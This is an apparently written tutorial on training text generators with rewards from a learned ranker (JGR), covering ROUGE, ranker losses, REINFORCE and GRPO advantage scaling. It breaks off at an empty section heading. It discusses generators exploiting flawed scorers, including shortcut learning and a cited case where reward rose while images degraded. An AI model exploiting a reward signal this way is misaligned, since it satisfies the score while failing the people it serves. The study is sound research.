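# Training a text generator on rewards from a learned ranker, and how the generator can exploit the ranker

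## Generators, rankers and rewards: the background

A text generator is a model that produces text from an input, such as a summary of a news article, a translation of a sentence or a reply in a conversation. A ranker is a second model that reads the same input and several candidate texts, then scores each candidate, with higher scores for better ones. Researchers first used rankers to choose among finished texts. The scores can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and adjusts its behaviour according to the score each one receives. *Joint Generator-Ranker Learning for Natural Language Generation* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2022) introduced Joint Generator-Ranker training (JGR), which uses the ranker's scores as rewards and trains the two models in turn.

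### What likelihood training rewards

CNN/DailyMail is a standard collection of news articles with human-written summaries. In one article, Chris Ramsey, the manager of the football club Queens Park Rangers (QPR), says before a match against Chelsea that he will shake hands with Chelsea's captain, John Terry. The football authorities had banned and fined Terry years earlier for racist remarks to a QPR player. *SimCLS* (Liu and Liu, 2021) shows the human summary, which opens with the handshake, beside one from BART, a widely used pre-trained generator. BART's summary opens with the ban and the fine, adds that Terry will play on Sunday, and ends with another player's injury. All of this is in the article, but BART's summary omits the handshake, which was the news.

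BART learned to summarise by likelihood training. A generator builds a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $x$ is the article, $y$ is the reference (the human-written summary) and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reference before token $t$. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to each token that the human writer actually used.

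During training the preceding words always come from the reference, but in use they come from the model's own output, so one odd choice early on puts the model in a context unlike any it trained on. This problem is known as exposure bias. The loss also doesn't rank a decent summary above a poor one if neither is the reference. Liu, Liu and colleagues point out in *BRIO* (2022) that a model with zero loss would give zero probability to every summary except the reference, however good. To test how much this matters, they generated candidate summaries with BART, picked the best and worst for each article by word overlap with the reference, and compared the probabilities BART gave the two. BART gave the better candidate the higher probability 54.80% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

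### Why the most probable text is often a poor one

Most systems choose their output by probability. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps several promising partial texts at each step and outputs the most probable finished text it finds. Both methods approximate a search for the single most probable text, or mode, which usually takes too much computation to find exactly.

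Searching exactly for a model's most probable output makes the results worse, because that output is often empty. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, ran an exact search on an English–German translation model and found that the most probable translation was empty for more than half of the test sentences. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, found the same for 57.7% of inputs to a Chinese–English model and for 70.7% of prompts to LLaMA-7B, a general language model with seven billion parameters. The rate was lower, at 16% and 7.7%, for two versions of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions.

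Yoshida and colleagues explain this with arithmetic that assumes no error in the model. Suppose a short sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training examples carry one of 10 bad outputs instead. Each good translation then has probability $(1-\epsilon)/20$ and each bad output $\epsilon/10$, so a good translation is more likely than a bad one as long as $\epsilon$ is below one third. A scientific paper might have $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, in which case a good abstract is more likely than a bad one only if $\epsilon$ is below about $7.9 \times 10^{-30}$. The probability is spread over so many good abstracts that almost any repeated piece of junk is more likely than any one of them, even though a random sample would almost never be junk.

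Researchers disagree about whether the mode, a model's most probable text, is worth generating. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that it is inherently undesirable because a text that is maximally predictable at every step carries almost no information. Yoshida and colleagues, however, found that the most probable translation of a given length was nearly always fluent if that length was long enough, although the computation required limited their search to 12 tokens or fewer. For open-ended writing, *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) cites evidence that quality rises with probability up to a point and then falls. On either view, probability alone is a weak guide to which of several plausible texts is best.

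### Generate, then rank

The remedy is to let the generator produce several candidates and have a second model pick one. The potential gain is large. *SummaReranker* (Ravaut, Joty and Chen, 2022) took 15 beam-search candidates per article from PEGASUS, another summarisation model. The most probable candidate averaged 44.23 on ROUGE-1, a word-overlap score out of 100, while the highest-scoring of the 15 averaged 51.06. With 60 candidates from four decoding methods, the highest-scoring averaged 57.70. These maxima somewhat overstate the candidates' quality, because picking the candidate that best matches the reference summary also favours chance matches of wording.

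A ranker has to choose without a reference summary, because a new article has none. Liu and Liu built theirs on RoBERTa, a pre-trained model that encodes text but doesn't generate it, and trained it to order 16 BART candidates by ROUGE score given only the article. On CNN/DailyMail, BART's ordinary output scored 44.39 on ROUGE-1 and a random pick from the 16 scored 43.98, so choosing by probability added only 0.41 points. The ranker's pick scored 46.67 and the best available candidate 54.36, so the ranker achieved a little under a quarter of the possible gain over BART's ordinary output. For the QPR article, the ranker's pick did include the handshake.

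*A Decoding Algorithm for Length-Control Summarization Based on Directed Acyclic Transformers* (2025) still uses this arrangement, adding a RoBERTa ranker to a quite different kind of generator and training the ranker to predict which candidate shares the most words with the reference. But such a ranker can only choose among the candidates the generator produces, and producing the extra candidates takes more computation each time. Shen and colleagues object that training the two models in separate phases also wastes the ranker's feedback, since the generator never learns from it.

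### ROUGE and BLEU

Most of this work uses ROUGE for both the labels and the test scores. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of measures that count the units a machine summary shares with human reference summaries. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. Recall is the count divided by the length of the reference, and precision is the count divided by the length of the machine summary. Summarisation papers usually report the F-score, which combines the two.

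Take the reference "queens park rangers host chelsea on sunday", which has seven words and six adjacent pairs, and two candidates:

| Candidate | Reference words shared | Reference pairs shared | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-2 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chelsea host queens park rangers on sunday | 7 of 7 | 3 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| qpr play chelsea at loftus road this sunday | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

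The first candidate puts the match at the wrong ground but gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score, while the second is correct (Loftus Road is QPR's stadium) and scores close to zero. A formula based on shared words doesn't account for the fact that "qpr" and "queens park rangers" name the same club, or that swapping the subject and object of "host" changes the claim.

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed the BLEU metric for machine translation in *BLEU* (2002). It measures the share of the candidate's words, pairs and longer runs of words that also occur in the reference, and averages across the lengths. A one-word candidate could score perfectly that way, so BLEU multiplies the result by a penalty for brevity. Papineni and colleagues offered it as a cheap substitute for human judges, whose evaluations can take months. Such formulas are still substitutes for human judgment. They can rank systems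 usefully when averaged over thousands of texts, but they can be badly wrong about a single text, and a reward applies to single texts.

Swapping one variant of ROUGE for another helps little. Ravaut and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.977 between ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L across summaries. BARTScore, which uses a pre-trained language model, correlated with ROUGE-1 at only 0.662, so it evidently measures something more. Shen and colleagues similarly argue that their ranker's score can carry information about meaning that surface matching lacks. But the ranker learns from labels computed with overlap formulas, so any information about meaning beyond those labels must come from RoBERTa's earlier training and from the input text, which ROUGE does not use.

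### Training on a score

Training the generator on such scores requires a different method from likelihood training. Each score applies to a finished text, which the generator produces by sampling discrete tokens one at a time. Ordinary training computes how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, and that calculation cannot pass back through the sampling steps.

Policy-gradient methods go around the obstacle. The generator, which reinforcement learning calls the policy, samples several texts for one input. A scorer gives each text a reward. The training step then makes the tokens of high-scoring texts more probable and those of low-scoring texts less probable. In REINFORCE, the basic version, which Liu, Xu and colleagues describe in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), the direction of the update is

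$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R(x,y) - b(x)\big)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the generator with parameters $\theta$, $R(x,y)$ is the reward of text $y$ for input $x$, and $b(x)$ is a baseline, often the average reward of the sampled texts. If three summaries earn 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the baseline is their average, 0.4. The update then pushes the probability of the first summary up and that of the third down, and doesn't push the second either way.

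The generator now trains on its own output, which eases exposure bias, and the reward is based on the text as a whole. But estimates from a few samples are noisy, and training can become unstable. Liu and Liu gave that as a reason to keep to supervised training. The method can also use a reward from any source. It makes whatever raises the reward more likely, whether or not a reader would think the text was better.

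### Four kinds of scorer

Several kinds of model can supply the reward, and papers often use the names of these models loosely. The models differ mainly in what their training labels distinguish.

| Scorer | What it learns to tell apart | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ranker | Better and worse candidates for the same input | In JGR, a metric such as ROUGE or BLEU |
| Preference reward model | Responses that people preferred and responses they rejected | Human comparisons |
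| Discriminator | Human-written and machine-generated texts | The origin of each text |
| Correctness verifier | Right and wrong answers | An answer key or a test |

A preference reward model is closely related to the ranker. It is usually trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, $-\log \sigma(R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^-))$, where $y^+$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ converts the difference to a probability. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the model learns an order but no absolute scale. Human labels can reflect qualities that no overlap formula detects, but they are expensive and include annotators' mistakes.

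Discriminators come from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator is trained to produce output that the discriminator classifies as real. Every candidate from the generator is labeled "generated", so the labels don't distinguish better candidates from worse ones. Shen and colleagues compared a discriminator with a ranker on CNN/DailyMail, using the average of three ROUGE scores. BART scored 35.45 after likelihood training alone, their GAN version 34.98, and the JGR generator 37.93. The result is consistent with the difference in labels, but it is a single comparison on one dataset by the inventors of the winning method.

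Developers typically train a learned verifier to classify a solution's final answer as correct or incorrect. Where an answer key exists, a program can replace the learned model by checking the answer or running unit tests on generated code. These rule-checked rewards have no training data to go out of date, but they require tasks with checkable answers, which rules out most summarisation and dialogue.

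### Where JGR stands, and the problem it addresses

JGR dates from 2022, and its models were small by today's standards. The generator was BART-large and the ranker RoBERTa-large, each with a few hundred million parameters. Shen and colleagues tested the pair on news summarisation, conversation summarisation, question generation and dialogue, but note that they had not tried very large models such as GPT-3. JGR's numbers therefore may not carry over to current systems.

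According to the 2025 survey by Liu and colleagues, preference reward models came into use for training large language models around 2022, in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Rewards checked by rules became prominent later, with models that reason at length about mathematics and code. Learned scorers are still used where there is no answer key, or where a single judgment at the end of a long solution gives too little guidance. Some current algorithms also sample a group of responses to each prompt and compare each reward with the group's average, much as JGR does with its candidates.

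All the learned scorers are reliable only on texts like those they trained on. The survey reports an experiment in which a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.69% after the experimenters replaced some words in the responses with random ones. The problem arises even when the generator never changes. Ravaut and colleagues noted that a summariser's output on its training articles differs from its output on new ones, so a ranker trained on the former would be used on candidates unlike its training data. They split the training set in two, trained one generator on each half, and used each generator to produce candidates for the half it had not trained on.

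That precaution works when the generator doesn't change. Under reinforcement learning, each update moves the generator towards whatever the ranker scores highly, including texts whose high scores are mistakes. If the ranker is frozen, meaning it isn't trained any further, the texts it scores become less and less like its training examples. JGR instead trains the ranker again at intervals on the generator's latest candidates.

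## Training the ranker on the generator's own candidates

A ranker that supplies rewards has to tell apart texts from the same generator, which often differ by only a phrase or two. JGR therefore trains the ranker on the generator's own candidates. The generator writes several candidates for an input, a metric grades each one against the human reference, and the ranker learns to score the best above the worst.

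### From candidates to training examples

The code that Shen and colleagues released goes through these steps for each CNN/DailyMail article:

1. The generator writes 16 candidate summaries.
2. A formula grades each candidate against the reference: ROUGE-1 divided by 0.45, plus ROUGE-2 divided by 0.2, plus ROUGE-L divided by 0.4, with each ROUGE score on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. The program sorts the candidates by grade. It keeps the top one as the positive example and the bottom two as negatives, and drops the other 13.
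4. The ranker reads the article with each of the three remaining candidates and gives each candidate a score.
5. A training step changes the ranker's parameters so that the positive's score rises relative to the scores of the negatives.

The divisors are close to the scores of a good summariser, so each of the three measures adds about 1 to a typical grade. Without the divisors, ROUGE-2 would have little influence on the order because its scores are much lower than the other two.

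The formula varies by task. For question generation, Shen and colleagues' code combines ROUGE-L, BLEU and METEOR, which also gives credit for matching word stems and synonyms. For dialogue, it combines two versions of BLEU with a bonus for variety, based on the share of words and word pairs in a reply that are not repeats. The code leaves this bonus out of the metric reward it gives the generator directly, so the bonus can influence the generator's reward only through the ranker.

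The ranker's input is the candidate and the first 400 tokens of the article, without the reference. The generator receives up to 1,020 tokens of the article, so the ranker can't check details that appear only after its own cutoff, although news articles usually put the main facts first. RoBERTa processes each pair of article and candidate separately, and two small layers on top turn its output into a single number. Only the training loss compares candidates with each other, so a trained ranker can score one candidate without the others.

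The generator writes candidates for articles it has already been trained on by likelihood. Ravaut and colleagues split their training set to avoid this overlap. The overlap matters more if the ranker must later choose among summaries of new articles than if its scores serve as rewards, because the generator will receive those rewards on the same articles.

### The softmax loss and its free level

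Write $s^+$ for the ranker's score of the positive and $s^-_j$ for its score of negative number $j$. The ranker's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ranker}} = -\log \frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+} + \sum_j e^{s^-_j}}.$$

The fraction is a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It gives the probability the ranker assigns to the positive being the best of the group. This kind of loss is called contrastive because it depends on how one example compares with others.

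Suppose the ranker scores three summaries of the article about the QPR manager. It gives 1.0 to the summary with the best grade, and 0.2 and −0.4 to the other two.

| Summary | Score $s$ | $e^s$ | Probability | Gradient of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.59 | −0.41 |
| First negative | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.26 | +0.26 |
| Second negative | −0.4 | 0.67 | 0.15 | +0.15 |

The loss is $-\log 0.59$, or about 0.53. Three equal scores would have given 1.10. The last column shows how fast the loss changes as each score rises. Training moves each score in the direction that reduces the loss, so it raises the positive's score and lowers the two negatives' scores. It lowers the first negative's score more because that score was closer to the positive's.

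Adding 5 to every score changes the scores to 6.0, 5.2 and 4.6 and multiplies each exponential by $e^5 \approx 148$. This factor appears in both the top and the bottom of the fraction and cancels, so the probability is still 0.59 and the loss is still 0.53. The same holds for any other constant, and the constant can differ from one article to the next.

The gradients in the table add up to zero for the same reason. The ranker's last layer adds a constant to every score, and the gradient for that constant is the sum of the gradients for the scores, so this loss never changes it. The overall level of the scores is a by-product of the ranker's initial weights and of changes that training made to widen the gaps between scores.

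The gaps between scores affect the loss. Doubling the original scores to 2.0, 0.4 and −0.8 raises the positive's probability to 0.79 and lowers the loss to 0.23. Once the order is right, wider gaps always lower the loss, so the scores tend to spread out during training. A wide gap means that the ranker separates two candidates with confidence, but it doesn't necessarily mean that one is much better, because the loss uses only the labels "positive" and "negative", not the difference between the ROUGE grades.

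A summary that scores 3 for one article is not necessarily better than a summary that scores 1 for another, because the overall level of the scores can differ between articles. Subtracting the average score of an article's candidates removes this level before the generator is updated, but anyone comparing the values of ranker rewards and metric rewards has to correct for it.

### Pairs, full lists and separate labels

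With a single negative, the softmax loss becomes $-\log \sigma(s^+ - s^-)$, which is the Bradley-Terry loss used for preference reward models. JGR's loss extends this pairwise loss to several negatives. A developer who has grades for all the candidates could instead apply the Bradley-Terry loss to every pair, with the higher-graded candidate as the positive.

The Plackett-Luce loss uses the whole order at once. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best candidate from the full list, then the best of those that remain, and so on down. For three candidates with scores $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, from best to worst, the probability of the correct order is

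$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}}.$$

The first factor is the probability in JGR's loss. The second depends on the order of the two lower candidates, which doesn't affect JGR's loss. With scores of 1.0, 0.2 and −0.4, the factors are 0.59 and 0.65, so their product is 0.38 and the loss is 0.97.

The released code also includes a binary loss, which labels the positive 1 and every negative 0 and treats each score separately. The table compares all four losses on the same scores, then with 5 added to each score, and then with the two lower candidates' scores swapped.

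| Loss | Original scores | 5 added to each | Lower two exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax contrastive (JGR) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Bradley-Terry, average of all pairs | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Plackett-Luce | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.57 |
| Binary | 0.54 | 3.27 | 0.54 |

Only the binary loss determines the absolute level of the scores, because it compares each score with zero instead of with the other scores. That makes scores more comparable across inputs, but the labels aren't comparable across inputs, because the best of 16 poor summaries is labeled 1 and the worst of 16 excellent ones is labeled 0.

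The last alternative in the code is a margin loss on all pairs. The loss is zero once each candidate scores 0.01 above the next one down, with larger margins required between candidates further apart in the order. It is already zero for the scores in the example, so training would stop, whereas the softmax loss would keep widening the gaps.

A loss over the full order trains the ranker on middling candidates, which JGR's training discards even though they make up most of the texts the ranker will later score. But a full order treats every small difference in ROUGE as a real difference in quality, and many such differences reflect only whether a candidate happened to use the same word as the reference.

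### Which candidates make useful examples

Shen and colleagues tested several ways of choosing the examples on CNN/DailyMail. For each, they trained a generator and a ranker together and reported the average of three ROUGE scores, once for the generator's ordinary output and once for the candidate the ranker picked. BART scored 35.45 after likelihood training alone.

| Positive | Negatives | Generator's output | Ranker's pick |
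|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate | Worst candidates | 37.93 | 38.57 |
| Human reference | Generated candidates | 36.82 | 35.63 |
| Best candidate | Random candidates | 35.92 | 37.01 |
| Best candidate | Highest-scoring of the rest | 35.49 | 35.40 |

The choice of negatives for training the ranker changed the generator's score by 2.44 points, nearly as much as JGR's whole gain over BART. When the negatives were the runners-up, the generator barely improved on BART, and the candidate the ranker picked was slightly worse than the generator's ordinary output.

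This is a little surprising, since near misses are often the most useful negatives in contrastive training. Label noise is a likely explanation. ROUGE can give two equally good summaries different scores because one writes "QPR" and the other "Queens Park Rangers". The softmax loss then trains the ranker to score them differently, even if it had already given both the same score. The worst of 16 candidates is more likely to have a real fault, such as leaving out the main news.

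With the ranker trained on random negatives, the ranker's pick was 1.09 points better than the generator's output, compared with 0.64 points for the ranker trained on best against worst. The larger gain doesn't show that it is the better ranker, because each ranker chose from a different generator's candidates. A ranker may also add less when its generator has already learned much of what it can from that ranker.

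The two columns also rank the middle rows in opposite order. Training the ranker with the human reference as the positive produced a better generator than training it with random negatives, but worse picks. How well a ranker chooses among finished texts is therefore an imperfect guide to how well its rewards train a generator, though four configurations on one dataset are too few to show how imperfect.

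### The shortcut when the positive is always human-written

If every positive is a human reference and every negative comes from BART, any pattern in BART's summaries that human writing lacks is enough to tell the two apart, such as a typical sentence length or a common way to open a summary. The ranker can lower its loss a long way by detecting such patterns, without learning which summaries cover the article well. This can happen even though the human reference seems the natural positive, since the metric treats it as the ideal text.

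Researchers call this a shortcut, a feature that predicts the training labels but isn't what the ranker was meant to learn. The shortcut fails when the ranker compares candidates with one another, because they all come from BART. The ranker may then prefer whichever candidate looks least like BART's usual writing.

The results in the table fit this explanation. When the ranker was trained with the reference as the positive example, the candidate it ranked highest scored 1.19 points below the generator's ordinary output. The generator still scored 1.37 points above plain BART, but the ranker may have contributed little to that gain, because JGR also gives the generator a metric reward and continues its likelihood training.

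Taking the positive from the generator's own candidates means the ranker can't distinguish it from the negatives by origin, but the ranker can still learn other shortcuts. If the candidates with the highest ROUGE scores tend to be longer than those with the lowest, length will predict the label, and the ranker may learn to reward it.

### SeqGAN and RankGAN

Earlier researchers based the reward entirely on the difference between human and machine text. In *SeqGAN*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained a discriminator on equal numbers of real and generated sequences and used its output to train the generator. They point out that BLEU can grade a translation, but there may be no formula that accurately scores a poem or a chatbot's reply. Their approach needs only a collection of real texts instead of a metric, and no one has to label the examples by hand.

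The discriminator scores finished texts, so Yu and colleagues had to estimate how much each word contributed to the score. At each position, they had the generator complete the text several times, scored every completion and averaged the scores. A word that tends to lead to convincing texts gets a high reward even if the rest of that text turned out badly.

RankGAN replaced the discriminator's yes-or-no judgment with a ranking. Lin, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Ranking for Language Generation*, argued that a binary label is too restrictive for something as varied as language. Their ranker turns each sentence into a vector and measures its similarity to a human-written sentence $u$. A softmax then compares sentence $s$ with the others in a set $\mathcal{C}'$:

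$$P(s \mid u, \mathcal{C}') = \frac{e^{\gamma\,\alpha(s,u)}}{\sum_{s' \in \mathcal{C}'} e^{\gamma\,\alpha(s',u)}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the cosine similarity of two vectors, at most 1, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly a small difference in similarity affects the result. If a human sentence has similarity 0.8 and a generated one 0.5, the human sentence gets a probability of 0.57 with $\gamma = 1$ and 0.95 with $\gamma = 10$. The reward for a generated sentence is this probability, averaged over several choices of $u$. These choices are random human sentences, because the generator works without an input and so has no particular target text.

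RankGAN's ranker uses a formula similar to JGR's but learns something different. Its training objective raises the scores of human sentences when they are compared with generated ones, and lowers the scores of generated sentences when they are compared with human ones. Although the scores are graded, the labels record only whether a sentence was written by a human or the generator, and never mark one generated sentence as better than another.

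Lin and colleagues compared RankGAN with likelihood training, SeqGAN and a generator that used BLEU as its reward. In one test, they used a randomly initialised neural network instead of human authors to produce the training data, so that they could compute exactly how improbable each generated sequence was under that network. They also tested the generators on Chinese poems and image captions, and asked native or proficient speakers to rate samples from 1 to 10.

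| Method | Improbability under the artificial author (lower is better) | Poems, BLEU-2 | Poems, human rating | Captions, human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 9.038 | 0.667 | – | – |
| BLEU as reward | 8.946 | – | – | – |
| SeqGAN | 8.736 | 0.738 | 3.58 | 3.44 |
| RankGAN | 8.247 | 0.812 | 4.52 | 4.61 |
| Human writers | – | – | 6.69 | 6.42 |

RankGAN scored better than the other trained models on every measure in the table. The first measure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a generator that repeated the artificial author's most probable sequence forever would score very well on it. The human ratings, from 57 participants for the poems and 28 for the captions, are more convincing. The generated sentences were still poor by later standards. RankGAN's sample captions include "This bathroom has brown bench", and SeqGAN's include "A tennis player who is in the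 ocean".

### Discriminators with a stronger generator

The advantage disappeared when the generator was BART. Shen and colleagues trained two GAN versions, which scored 34.98 and 34.49 on CNN/DailyMail, both below plain BART's 35.45.

The strength of the generator may explain much of the difference. SeqGAN and RankGAN trained small recurrent networks that often produced broken sentences, so making their text look more human also tended to make it better. BART already writes fluently. Its summaries may differ from human ones mostly in minor habits of style, and the faults that matter to a reader, such as a missing handshake, can occur in text that looks human. The ROUGE comparison also favours JGR's ranker, because it was trained on ROUGE and the discriminator was not.

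In an appendix, Shen and colleagues write the discriminator's reward as the logarithm of a probability and call it "always positive", but a probability is at most 1, so its logarithm can't be positive. For example, if the discriminator gives two summaries probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 of being human-written, the logarithms are −1.20 and −2.30.

The phrase does fit SeqGAN's actual reward. Yu and colleagues use the discriminator's probability without a logarithm, so the two summaries would earn 0.3 and 0.1. The survey *Neural Text Generation* (2018) gives the reward in the same form. In SeqGAN, the logarithm appears only in the loss that trains the discriminator, which may be where the appendix's logarithm came from.

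SeqGAN's update also subtracts no baseline from the reward, so it pushes up the probability of both summaries, the first three times as strongly as the second. If the JGR baseline really used the logarithm without subtracting an average, it would push both probabilities down. A constant shift in the rewards can make individual updates noisier, but its effect cancels out over many samples, so the sign alone can't explain the low GAN scores.

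## Turning ranker scores into rewards

JGR scores each candidate with its ranker and with a metric such as ROUGE. It adds the two scores, compares the total with the average for all the article's candidates, and uses the difference to adjust the generator's probabilities. The two scores are on different scales, which largely determines which one has more influence on training.

### The generator's loss, term by term

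For an article $x$ with reference $y$, the generator writes $K$ candidates $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_K$. Candidate $i$ earns the reward

$$R_i = m(\hat y_i, y) + s(x, \hat y_i),$$

where $m$ is its metric score and $s$ is its ranker score. Subtracting the average reward of the $K$ candidates gives the advantage, $A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_j R_j$. The generator's loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) \;-\; \sum_i A_i \sum_t \log p(\hat y_{i,t} \mid \hat y_{i,<t}, x).$$

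The first term is the ordinary likelihood loss on the human reference. The second is REINFORCE with the candidates' average reward as the baseline, which weights each candidate's log-probability by that candidate's reward minus the average.

Every token in a candidate gets the same advantage. If a summary reports the handshake correctly but names the wrong ground, a positive advantage makes both statements more probable. SeqGAN estimated a separate reward for each word, which required generating many extra completions. JGR instead relies on averaging over many articles and candidates, which makes patterns more probable if they appear mostly in high-reward texts and less probable if they appear mostly in low-reward ones.

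Making a poor candidate less probable makes other texts more probable without controlling which ones, and some could be worse. The likelihood term counters this by continuing to move probability towards the human summary. Many other systems use a KL penalty for a similar purpose, which penalizes the generator for moving away from the starting model.

JGR subtracts an average that includes the candidate's own reward. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a widely used training library, describes a variant that subtracts the average of the other candidates' rewards instead. This multiplies every advantage by $K/(K-1)$, which is 4/3 for four candidates and 8/7 for eight. Since this factor is the same for all candidates, the variant only gives the second term of the loss slightly more weight.

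### A worked example with four candidates

Suppose the generator writes four summaries of an article. The table splits each advantage into the part from the metric and the part from the ranker.

| Candidate | Metric score | Ranker score | Reward | Metric's part | Ranker's part | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 1.2 | 1.60 | +0.10 | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| Second | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.45 | +0.05 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
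| Third | 0.30 | 0.9 | 1.20 | 0.00 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Fourth | 0.15 | −0.6 | −0.45 | −0.15 | −1.00 | −1.15 |

The average reward is 0.70. Training makes the third candidate more probable and the second less probable, although the second has the higher metric score. With the metric alone, the second would have become slightly more probable and the third's probability would not have changed. The ranker's scores determine the outcome because they span 1.8, compared with 0.25 for the metric.

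*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives the correlation between each reward in a sum and the resulting advantage. If the rewards are unrelated and there are many candidates, this correlation is the reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. Two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 would have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage.

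The full formula also accounts for correlation between rewards, such as the metric and the ranker here. In the example, the metric has a standard deviation of 0.09 and a correlation of 0.85 with the advantage, while the ranker has a standard deviation of 0.70 and a correlation of almost 1. The metric already correlates with the ranker at 0.82, so a reward made from the ranker alone would have followed the metric nearly as well as the sum does.

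### Adding a constant and changing the scale

The arbitrary level of the ranker's scores does no harm here, because subtracting the average removes any constant added to all of them.

A change of scale doesn't cancel. If a factor $a$ multiplies every ranker score, the advantage becomes

$$A_i = (m_i - \bar m) + a\,(s_i - \bar s),$$

where the bars mark averages over the candidates. So $a$ acts as the ranker's weight in the sum.

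| Change to the ranker scores | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.90 | −0.25 | +0.50 | −1.15 |
| 5 added to each | +0.90 | −0.25 | +0.50 | −1.15 |
| Doubled | +1.70 | −0.55 | +1.00 | −2.15 |
| Divided by 10 | +0.18 | +0.02 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Divided by 20 | +0.14 | +0.035 | +0.025 | −0.20 |

When the ranker's scores shrink to less than a sixth of their original size, the second candidate's advantage becomes positive. Below a sixteenth, it exceeds the third candidate's advantage.

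JGR does not directly set the ranker's weight in the reward. The softmax loss keeps widening the gaps between scores, so the ranker's share of the reward can grow during training even if its ranking of the candidates stays the same. The metric's units matter just as much. A difference of 0.10 in ROUGE-1 counts for 0.10 on the raw scale, but for 0.22 when divided by 0.45, as Shen and colleagues do when they grade candidates for the ranker.

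### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is an algorithm that many developers use to train large language models to reason. Like JGR, it subtracts the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt from each response's reward, but it then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, that standard deviation is 0.78, so the four advantages become 1.15, −0.32, 0.64 and −1.47.

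The division keeps the signs and the order the same, so it doesn't restore the metric's influence over the second and third candidates. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the divided advantage doesn't change when the whole reward is shifted or multiplied by a positive number. But the whole reward is a sum, and Ichihara and colleagues prove that rescaling a single component can change the order of the candidates, with or without the division.

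Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each input counts. If a second article's candidates receive rewards of 0.72, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.68, the best candidate has an advantage of 0.02 without the division, and the update barely affects it. With the division, its advantage is 1.41, more than the 1.15 for the clear winner in the first article.

A gap of 0.02 between a learned scorer's scores is often just error. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Pref-GRPO* for image generation, where reward models often give similar pictures nearly equal scores. They call the result an "illusory advantage" and blame it for runs in which the reward kept rising while the pictures turned unnaturally dark or oversaturated. They replaced the scores with win rates from a model that compares two images at a time. Computing win rates from JGR's ranker scores wouldn't have the same effect, because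 even a gap of 0.02 would count as a full win.

With pass-or-fail rewards, the effect depends on how hard the prompt is. If four of eight answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.5 and each right answer gets an advantage of 1. If seven are right, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the one wrong answer gets −2.65. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that the formula therefore "shouts loudest" about prompts that are almost decided. That is true of the single wrong answer, but the absolute values of the advantages sum to 5.3 in the seven-to-one group and 8 in the even group.

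*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the exact effect for large groups. Let $p$ be the model's success rate on a prompt. Without the division, training raises the average of $p$, so a small improvement counts the same on every prompt. With the division, training raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, and a small improvement counts for

$$\frac{d}{dp}\,2\arcsin\sqrt{p} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

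This weight is 2 when the model succeeds half the time and about 10 when it succeeds 99% of the time. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm, leaves out the division so that very easy and very hard prompts don't get extra weight.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two candidates, the division keeps just the sign of the difference between their rewards, so rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same update as rewards of 0 and 2. The paper also shows that the division can affect where training ends up. When the reward included a bonus for diverse answers, the division moved the probabilities at which training settled by up to 0.19, and a trained nine-billion-parameter model ended within 0.01 of the prediction.

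JGR subtracts the average score of an article's candidates but doesn't divide by the spread of the scores, so candidates with nearly equal scores have little effect on the generator's update. The drawback is that updates grow as the score gaps widen. Dividing by the spread would keep their size steady, but would give small gaps, which may be noise, as much weight as large ones.

### Scaling the metric and the ranker separately

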